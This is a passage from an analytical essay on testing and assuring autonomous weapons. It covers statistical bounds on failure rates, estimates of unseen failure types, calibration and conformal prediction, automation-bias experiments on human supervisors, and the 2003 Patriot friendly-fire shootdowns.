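To see how it works, take an invented weapon with an engineering goal of 1 failure in 10,000. The assessor is 90 percent confident that it meets the goal, and the army wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, a good weapon only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just worse than 1 in 1,000, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After *n* clean trials the confidence is

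0.9 × 0.9999^*n* / (0.9 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.999^*n*)

This reaches 95 percent after about 830 trials, compared with about 3,000 for a sealed box. If the assessor had started with only 10 percent confidence in the goal, it would have taken about 5,700 trials.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked how far a car must drive without a fatality to show that it is as safe as a human driver. The ordinary calculation gives 275 million miles. Conservative Bayesian inference gives 69 million if the assessor is 90 percent confident before testing that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if the assessor is 10 percent confident.

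Most of the reduction in testing therefore comes from the prior belief, which needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and may not need machine learning, because engineers can check such a subsystem by established methods. It could also rest on the maker's track record. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a development method succeed *n* times out of *n* should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nine successes would justify about 91 percent, provided that the tenth product is like the others, but they knew of no convincing way to measure how alike two pieces of software are.

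A developer that wants to sell a weapon might assert the 90 percent without evidence, which would eliminate more than 2,000 trials in the example. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), an assessment of ways to shorten the road testing of automated cars, concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving. A rule could accept prior beliefs, but it would have to specify what evidence supports them and who, other than the developer, has examined it. Even then, if the only stated belief concerns a goal of 1 in 10,000, no number of failure-free trials will support a claim of anything better.

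The newest work applies the method to classifiers, which include target recognisers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or steps in. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger. They ask how much an assessor loses if the log records each failure but not its type.

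Recording the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs. After one failure, an assessor whose log shows only that a failure happened can always return to 95 percent confidence after enough further classifications without error. An assessor who knows the type of failure may never regain that confidence. Suppose the failure was a needless intervention. Before the test, this assessor could reasonably have believed that a good monitor's rare errors are all missed dangers. On that belief, a needless intervention proves that the monitor is not a good one, and confidence falls to zero. The assessor can avoid this only by justifying a minimum rate for each type of error.

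These theorems use illustrative numbers and describe an extreme sceptic, but their lesson still applies to weapons. A log entry of "one failure" could mean a missed tank or a bus that the recogniser mistook for a tank, and an official who cannot tell which may be more confident than the facts justify.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

An upper bound on the failure rate covers every kind of failure that the trials could have revealed. But an army can often guard against the kinds it knows about by repairing the software or keeping the weapon out of situations that cause them. It then needs to know the chance that the next run will produce a new kind of failure. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 already calls for something close to this. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) reports that manufacturers must prove through statistical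 testing that unknown scenarios carry a sufficiently low risk.

The basic tool is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. According to his colleague I. J. Good, Alan Turing devised it while breaking the Enigma codes in the Second World War. *STADS* (2018) cites Good's account and treats the search for software bugs like a biologist's search for new species.

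Suppose testers run a weapon 2,000 times and see several types of failure, five of them exactly once. Five of the runs then showed a type of failure seen in none of the other 1,999. Each run is as good a stand-in for the next one as any other, so the estimated chance that the next run will show a new type of failure is 5 in 2,000, or 0.25 percent. At that rate, testers should expect to wait about 400 runs for the next new type.

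The number of failure types seen many times has no effect on the estimate. A weapon that has failed in 40 ways, many times each, may be less likely to fail in a new way than one that has failed in five ways, once each.

Like any estimate from a sample, this one needs an upper bound, and the simplest bound is very loose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any mix of types. With 95 percent confidence, the true chance is within 1/*n* + 2.42 × √((ln 80)/*n*) of the estimate. For 2,000 runs that margin is more than 11 percentage points, so an official whose best guess is 0.25 percent could use this guarantee to say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance is below about 12 percent.

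A tester can do better by deciding in advance to use the first 1,000 runs to collect failure types and the next 1,000 as a check. If no new type appears in the second 1,000, the 3/*n* rule applies to new types just as it does to failures, and the chance of a new type on the next run is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The drawback is that the tester has to guess beforehand when new types will stop appearing.

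*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that in effect hedges across every possible starting point for the check, so the developer doesn't have to guess one. The method also lets a developer look at the bound after each run and stop as soon as it is low enough. With an ordinary bound this would be invalid, because a developer who keeps looking will eventually see a low value by chance.

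Researchers tested the method on records of AI coding assistants at work, after sorting the failures into 538 categories. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent. That is a lot of testing for a weak assurance, but these assistants failed often and in many ways, and a system with fewer kinds of failure would need fewer sessions. The figure comes from software agents and is not an estimate for weapons.

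Somebody also has to examine each session and decide whether it was a failure. When Li and colleagues let a language model do most of this and had its judgements checked on a sample, the number of reliable labels they needed fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. For a weapon, where each session may be a live flight, needing fewer labels would usually not justify running more sessions.

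The method can also show when fixing the faults found in testing barely lowers the failure rate. Imagine a recogniser with 10,000 separate flaws, each of which shows up once in a million runs, for a total failure rate of 1 percent. In 2,000 runs, testers will find about 20 of the flaws, nearly all of them once. Fixing those flaws lowers the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.998 percent. The Good-Turing estimate would still be about 1 percent, even though a list of 20 fixed hazards would look like excellent progress. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that road hazards may be spread in this way across so many rare triggering events that finding enough of them is not economically feasible.

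The estimate depends on what testers count as the same kind of failure. If a recogniser attacks a white caravan one day and a white van the next, testers could record two kinds of failure, each seen once, or one kind seen twice. The second choice lowers the estimate because it removes both failures from the count of kinds seen once. Li and colleagues suggest a practical definition, under which a failure is new if the measures in place against earlier failures would not have dealt with it. An army that used the estimate would have to settle such a definition before testing, or developers would be tempted to merge kinds of failure to lower the estimate.

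The estimate also does not describe how serious the next new failure will be. A 0.25 percent chance of a new failure could be the chance that a drone turns back too early or that it dives into a school. To judge the severity, an official still needs some measure of the harm the weapon could do.

Li and colleagues call the problem of estimating unseen failures "hopeless" if the chances of failure can change arbitrarily from one run to the next, because past runs carry no information about future ones. They can correct for a difference between test conditions and conditions in use if the testers know it exactly. For example, if a tester flew over snow twice as often as the army will, each new failure found over snow counts for half as much. But the correction works only for conditions that the tester sampled at known odds, and it cannot account for a condition that never appeared in the tests.

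An enemy who looks for flaws changes the chances in this way, so the 0.25 percent holds only for scenes that no enemy has set up. Testers can hire people to play the enemy and time how long they take to fool the weapon. This is useful, but it measures the skill and patience of those people.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

An official can still put a ceiling on the damage from untested conditions. Littlewood and Strigini recommend that, when a safety argument depends on an assumption, the assessor should at the very least calculate what follows if the system fails every time the assumption is false. Suppose that a weapon fails in 0.1 percent of missions in the conditions that testers tried, and that 5 percent of its missions will take place in conditions they never tried. The worst case is

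0.95 × 0.1 percent + 0.05 × 100 percent ≈ 5.1 percent

Almost all of the 5.1 percent worst-case failure rate comes from the 5 percent of use expected in untested conditions. If the developer spent years cutting the tested failure rate to a hundredth of its value, the worst case would fall only to 5.0 percent. If the army instead banned flights in untested conditions, and could enforce the ban, the worst case would fall at once to 0.1 percent. Testers could achieve the same improvement by running trials in those conditions. A careful official would also replace the 0.1 percent with its upper bound and be suspicious of the 5 percent, because it is a forecast about a war.

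A weapon is unlikely to fail on every mission in new conditions, so assuming a 100 percent failure rate is usually far too pessimistic. Experiments can show how much performance drops. Without them, an official who assumes 10 or 50 percent instead is guessing, and the developer will want the guess to be low.

Testing also usually covers some conditions much more thoroughly than others. Testers may have flown 10,000 times in clear weather and three times in fog. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good-Turing idea to estimate how much of a system's future work will fall in conditions with fewer than a minimum number of examples. An army could use this estimate to decide when the weapon should not act.

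Evidence gathered under one set of conditions can count partly toward a safety case under another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object to the common practice of accepting all of the old evidence or discarding all of it, and use conservative Bayesian inference to give it partial credit. In their example, a self-driving car has driven in a city through the winter and is about to drive there in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. Given that belief and some others about the car's reliability, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 from the summer.

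That is a ratio of about eight to one, for an easy move from winter driving to summer driving, which is probably safer. Further winter driving helps less and less because it cannot remove the 10 percent doubt about whether summer is safer. These numbers come from a worked example and would be different for another system.

Weapons often move from easier conditions to harder ones, such as from an empty test range to a town. An assessor then has no grounds for believing that the new conditions are no worse, and without that belief cannot use the method to count the old trials towards the new conditions. In the test-range example, 20 trials without a failure over a desert would leave the upper bound on the failure rate at 14 percent for the desert and, on the statistics alone, at 100 percent for the town.

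### What an update does to earlier evidence

A software update creates the same problem even if the weapon stays in the same place. Suppose a weapon completes 3,000 clean trials, engineers change its software, and it then completes another 100. An official who counts all 3,100 trials will put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.1 percent, while one who counts only the trials of the new version will put it at 3 percent. Both are making an assumption about the update, and the trials cannot show which is right.

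Testing may need to start again after each update, even though most updates are improvements. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. Engineers may remove one fault and introduce a worse one, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini saw to become confident that this had not happened was to run the new version for a long time.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving a self-driving car needs after an update. In their example, the car has already driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more driving. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million further miles. At 80 percent it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. The new version can need more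 driving than the old one did because the assessor had a direct reason to trust the old version but trusts the new one only by comparison, and in the worst case the old version was excellent and the update made it unsafe.

Confidence of 99 percent is hard to justify for a system with a learning component. In a conventional program, an engineer can sometimes show that a repair affects only one function. To stop a recogniser from attacking caravans, engineers would usually retrain it on pictures of caravans, which may alter many of the numbers it uses to recognise everything else. They should replay the recordings of all 3,000 old trials through the new version, because this takes little effort and will catch some mistakes. But a replay without errors shows only that the new version handles the recorded scenes. If the engineers used those scenes in the retraining, success on them is weak evidence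 about how the system will handle new ones.

Frequent updates limit what testing can prove. An army that runs 100 trials a day and updates its recogniser every month can collect at most about 3,000 trials of each version. Unless it can justify carrying over some of the earlier evidence, its upper bound on the failure rate will never fall below 0.1 percent. To show a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would have to leave the software unchanged for eight years, with every known flaw unfixed, while the enemy kept looking for new ones.

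## Experiments on whether the machine or its supervisor notices a failure

An army can limit the harm from an unforeseen failure only if someone or something detects it in time. Developers may promise that the weapon's software will hold fire when its confidence in a target is low, or that an operator will see an attack going wrong and stop it. Researchers have tested versions of both safeguards, nearly always in laboratories, and found that each works under much narrower conditions than a commander might assume.

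### Confidence that matches accuracy

Engineers often read a target recogniser's scores as probabilities. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the recogniser is right. For example, about 90 percent of the images it labels "propane tank" with 90 percent confidence should show propane tanks.

To measure calibration, a tester sorts test images into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. Suppose a recogniser is 95 percent confident about 600 images and correct on 93 percent of them, and 70 percent confident about another 400 and correct on 60 percent. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 percentage points.

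Scores can have a low calibration error without being useful. If a fifth of all images show propane tanks, software that gives every image a 20 percent chance of showing one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish a propane tank from a caravan.

Engineers can often repair poor calibration with little computation. In temperature scaling, they divide a network's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on images kept out of training. The repair relies on later images resembling the ones used to choose that number.

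Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested networks trained on two standard photograph collections, using test photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well for slight distortions, but its calibration error rose sharply for strong ones. Ensembles, which average the answers of several separately trained networks, performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

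In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the method with the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits gave by far the best probabilities when the researchers rotated or moved the digits a long way. An army that chose its software by accuracy on the test range would have rejected that method. When the researchers showed the networks images of things other than digits, most methods still gave highly confident answers.

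These networks are old, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current recognisers. But temperature scaling would have the same weakness on a newer network, because a correction fitted to one set of conditions carries no information about others. The distortions were also not designed to fool any particular network, whereas an enemy's would be. A rule that required 99 percent confidence before an attack would not have stopped the errors on images of static that Scharre describes.

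### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also add software that estimates how far an image departs from the training data, and make the weapon hold fire when the estimate is too high. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) calls this out-of-distribution detection and describes the usual measure of its performance, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

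A detector that scores well in tests can still raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar scenes and only 5 percent of familiar ones. If 100 of 100,000 scenes are unfamiliar, it will flag 95 of those and 4,995 familiar ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the flags will be right, and an operator will soon learn to dismiss them. The detector is much more useful as an automatic stop than as a warning to the operator, because a weapon that holds fire at every flag loses the army about 5 percent of its legitimate attacks, which it may well accept.

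It is harder to test such a detector against a failure nobody has imagined, because the experimenter has to choose the unfamiliar images. *GEPC* (2026) includes a test close to military use, which treated radar images of only waves as familiar and images containing a ship as unfamiliar. Success at this task shows that the software can separate ships from waves, but not that it would react to any strange object. Some detectors even need unfamiliar examples during training, as Ovadia and colleagues point out, so somebody has to think of those examples beforehand.

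A recogniser might confuse the imagined caravan with a propane tank because the two produce similar numbers inside the network. A detector that uses those same numbers to spot unfamiliar objects could then rate the caravan as entirely familiar.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of one label, the software gives a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. In the common version, for a 90 percent guarantee:

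1. Engineers set aside some labelled images that they did not use in training, say 99.
2. For each image they calculate how badly the correct label fits, for example as one minus the recogniser's score for that label.
3. They sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th as a cut-off.
4. For a new image, the software keeps every label that fits at least as well as the cut-off.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the misfit of its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of falling within the cut-off. This holds even for a bad recogniser, which produces larger sets of labels. An army could let a weapon attack only when the set contains "propane tank" and nothing else.

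The guarantee is weak for that purpose because it covers the average image, not the average attack. Among 1,000 images, about 100 sets may lack the correct label. If 200 of the sets contain only "propane tank", all 100 mistakes could be among them, and half the attacks would be wrong. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) states that average coverage does not imply coverage for any subgroup. A stricter guarantee also needs more data. If the permitted error is 1 in 1,000, the engineers need at least 999 labelled images; with fewer, the software must keep every label every time.

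The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the new image with any of the old ones would not change the odds. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee held on familiar test images but failed when the researchers changed only how often each diagnosis appeared. The equivalent for a weapon would be a move from a test range with many propane tanks to a city with few. The paper's remedy is to collect a new representative set in each setting and recalibrate, but an army can hardly label a representative set of images from a city it has not reached. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which calls violations of exchangeability "all too common", works with unlabelled data from the new conditions. Reconnaissance flights could supply that more easily.

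Other researchers have tried to make the guarantee hold when conditions change. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) mixed images from 26 domains in varying proportions. The standard method missed its target for some mixtures. A version built for the worst case met the target every time but overshot it badly, which for a weapon would mean prediction sets so large that the weapon rarely attacked anything. The paper's own methods met the target without overshooting as much, but the experiment did not test them on images from any new domain. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that coverage can hold across a class of shifts if someone specifies the class in advance, a task a lot like writing a hazard list.

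Aviation researchers have started to use conformal prediction on images taken from the air. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) deals with software that finds runways in camera images. Like a weapon, this software has to locate an object as well as name it. The paper mentions robust variants that keep the guarantee under adversarial perturbations, which are changes someone makes to an image to cause an error. Such guarantees usually assume a limit on how much the attacker changes, but no such limit applied to the people who hung plastic sheeting around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia.

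### Taking advice from a machine

When an operator has to approve each attack, the software in effect recommends a target and the operator accepts or rejects it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such recommendations more than their accuracy justifies.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

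They changed it in 23 percent of cases. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. The last figure is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

These percentages count all changes of mind, including sensible ones that followed correct advice. They probably understate how persuasive the advice was, because random advice would have agreed with about half of the first answers, leaving nothing to change.

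*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the picture. When the AI advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8 percent of cases and civilians in about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

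That is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets had volunteered for the study, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which the public was exposed to AI. The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The calculation uses 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who had agreed with the advice from the start.

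Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The advice was equally unreliable in both cases. An army that exaggerates how thoroughly it has tested a weapon may therefore make its operators more likely to accept the weapon's errors.

Other experiments found far more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot that had told them it could be wrong then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed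 their answer in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online.

Holbrook's participants took the task seriously, and they were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. But they could no longer see the evidence when the robot spoke, while the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. This may explain much of the gap between 8 percent and 58 percent, although the tasks and the people also differed in other ways. An operator who sees only a box labelled "tank" on a blurred image is in a situation closer to that of Holbrook's participants than to that of the cadets.

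A supervisor can miss a machine's error even with the evidence in view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good reputation, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

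Warning people that an AI system can make mistakes may do little while they are using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI system always misclassified one type of image. Participants misclassified that type 4 percent of the time without the system, 35 percent with it, and 32 percent with it if they had been told about possible errors.

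Software can still help operators. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports a search task in which participants looked for a letter T among Ls. Boxes marking its supposed position helped them find it even when the boxes were right only half the time. Human approval suits this kind of task because the targets were hard to find but easy to check. In a simulated military search for undersea threats, however, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that automatic cues did not improve detection when participants were alert, and that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

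### Noticing a failure without a prompt

The aircraft experiments tested whether people follow bad advice, not whether they notice that software has failed without warning. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon has to notice such failures, because nobody asks the supervisor anything before each attack.

Air traffic control is a closer comparison. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage a simulated sector with about eight aircraft on screen at a time. For half the students, the software found aircraft on a collision course and moved one out of the way. For the others, it only highlighted pairs that might collide and left the decision to the student. In both groups, the software missed six of the 30 conflicts without warning.

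Students took longer to resolve the missed conflicts when the software normally acted by itself. In both groups, students resolved fewer of them when their workload or tiredness was above their own average. An earlier meta-analysis cited in the paper found the same trade-off in other work. More automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but people recover less well when it fails. An operator who must approve each attack should therefore stay more alert than one who watches and can override, though approving each attack takes more effort.

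The students knew that the software would fail, and it failed about once every 15 minutes. A supervisor whose weapon fails once in 1,000 missions gets almost no practice and has little reason to keep watching for failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software of varying accuracy. If so, making a weapon more reliable may also make its supervisor less likely to catch the remaining failures. An official who assumes that the supervisor will still catch the same share of failures would then overestimate the benefit of the improvement.

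### One operator and many weapons

Armies want one person to supervise many drones, partly because a pilot for each drone is expensive. According to *GURU* (2026), field studies by Adams and colleagues in 2023 showed that one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the person's workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. *GURU* proposes that the supervisor should set the mission and its limits, authorise actions and handle exceptions, while the aircraft manage anything urgent themselves. This reduces the workload, but the supervisor will see only what the software classifies as an exception.

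In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) measured how well people keep track of a swarm. They showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips made no clear difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when the swarm suddenly grew by eight or more. Several participants described large increases as stressful or said they panicked. In a battle, the number of drones one person supervises could jump like this whenever another operator was killed or lost contact.

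Hunt and colleagues do not present the vanishing drone as a model of real failure, since software could usually report a missing aircraft. A drone flying towards the wrong building would probably be harder to spot, because its movement would look normal.

Supervisors may also misjudge how well they are keeping up. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to watch for other vehicles converging on a simulated car or drone. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, where hazards could also come from above and below. A vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard raised their awareness ratings without adding to their reported workload. But Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which self-ratings of this type followed people's confidence more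 closely than their knowledge. An army that bought the vests would need to measure separately whether operators caught more hazards.

Dealing with a failure takes further time. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a robot experiment in which failures lasted 313 seconds on average when the system assigned them to operators at random, and 258 seconds when it adapted the assignments. The share that the team resolved within the time limit rose from 69 to 85 percent. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers almost 11 kilometres in 258 seconds. The delay for a weapon could be much shorter, since aborting an attack may take the press of a button instead of a repair, but an army would have to measure it on its own equipment.

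### How much a rule can rely on either

A rule can reasonably require the weapon to hold fire whenever the system flags low confidence, an unfamiliar scene or a set of labels that contains more than an approved target. The weapon will abandon some missions as a result, and an enemy may provoke flags on purpose to make it turn back, but neither leads directly to an unintended engagement. The absence of a flag is a poor basis for permitting an attack. Outside the conditions in which testers tried the detector, an official should assume that it will miss every failure, and should not widen the operating envelope because the weapon has a detector.

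Operator intervention cannot count as a safeguard for a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which had no antenna. Where there is a link, the operator needs enough time to act and some evidence about the target other than the software's own label. A rule can require both, and can limit each operator to the number of weapons that operators have handled well in trials.

Officials also have to avoid treating the two safeguards as independent. Suppose automatic flags stop 90 percent of wrong attacks, and operators caught 90 percent of the failures in a trial. If the safeguards were independent, only 1 percent of wrong attacks would get past both. But operators who have come to rely on the flags may catch only 30 percent of the failures that the flags miss, so 7 percent of wrong attacks would get through.

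An army can measure that lower figure by inserting failures into exercises without telling the operators or triggering a flag. If operators stop all 30 inserted failures, the upper bound on the share they miss is about 10 percent, provided that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The resemblance will never be complete, because nobody can ethically put operators under fire for an experiment, and the fear, noise and lost sleep of combat may change how they respond. Testers can at least run the exercises at the end of a long shift and keep the inserted failures rare. They can also have people outside the project choose the failures to make them less predictable, but the exercises would still include only failures that somebody had thought of.

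## What accidents with automated weapons show

In a real accident, nobody chose the failure beforehand, and the crew's fear and tiredness were genuine. Official inquiries have reconstructed a few accidents with automated weapons in enough detail to show what failed, whether anyone had listed that hazard, what the operators saw, which rule changed afterwards, and how long that change took. In the best-documented case, the American Patriot system in 2003, people in the US Army had known about much of the danger for years, but this had not changed how crews used the weapon.

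### The Tornado

Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computers classify each one and show it as an icon to a crew in a truck. The system also sends out a coded query, known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. According to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its operators after the 2003 accidents.

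During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a Patriot crew saw the icon for one coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

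The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the chain of faults that the British inquiry board found. Patriot's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world; the board thought they should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure of a type that might not show in the cockpit. The airmen had a procedure for flying without IFF but could follow it only if they knew theirs had failed. The battery could also have queried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

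As at Three Mile Island, the attack happened only because several modest faults coincided. An encrypted IFF reply from the Tornado would have prevented it. A short delay before firing probably would have too, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

It is unclear how long the crew had to decide. The British board put it at about one minute, whereas *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an earlier review of the Army's work on human factors, put it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. In a minute, the crew might have called the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds they could have done little except accept or reject the icon.

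### The F/A-18

Commanders quickly had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This was meant to allow a second look at each target.

On 2 April, less than two weeks after the first shootdown, the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. The officer in charge at the battalion's command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired at once. The attack killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

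Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track on the radar, and that the interceptor's own seeker, which guides it near the end of its flight, then locked onto White's aircraft. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded instead that operators at two batteries and the command centre had mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile, and that the command centre had then ordered the launch of two interceptors. Central Command's summary did not explain how an aircraft could look like a missile on radar.

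Better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles would help if the radar misclassified a real aircraft, but not if it tracked something that did not exist. It may be too late to find out which happened. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relies partly on unnamed sources, reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

Central Command found that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The agreement would have been good evidence if the three observers had been independent, but they all depended on Patriot radars and software. If interference affected several radars at once, the matching reports showed only that the observers shared an error. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards together.

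Officers caught similar errors on two other occasions. According to Riggs, a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the icon for a second F/A-18, which was flying with White's, change to an enemy missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data. The next day, the battery that had shot White down had lost contact with the command centre when it saw 15 missile icons at once. The rules allowed it to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Human supervision worked both times because the officers had either enough time to check or a strong reason to doubt the machine.

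### What people already knew

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, and called this "not exactly a surprise". The system had done badly in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it.

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software could misclassify aircraft and missiles, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and the information did not reach training or battle procedures. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 warning about the use of automatic mode. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

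Soldiers in the region had more specific warnings. Before the invasion, Riggs was in a battalion command post in Kuwait when a contractor's employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" at soldiers watching a missile icon. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but an internal Army report found that nobody had passed this on to the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last email home, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns.

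Hawley may remember his warnings that came true better than those that didn't, and he has an interest in having been right, but the test results and poor performance in exercises do not depend on his memory. Most of the Patriot failures were therefore like the sheeted propane tanks: the problems were known, but nobody knew how often they would occur. The best candidate for a failure that nobody had listed is the interaction between standby launchers and automatic mode, an arrangement that was only days old.

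Hawley argues that human factors specialists can predict the kinds of errors people will make with automated systems, but are very poor at predicting when and how often. His warning could have justified restricting automatic mode until somebody had tested it among friendly aircraft, but not under a rule that required a probability before anyone acted.

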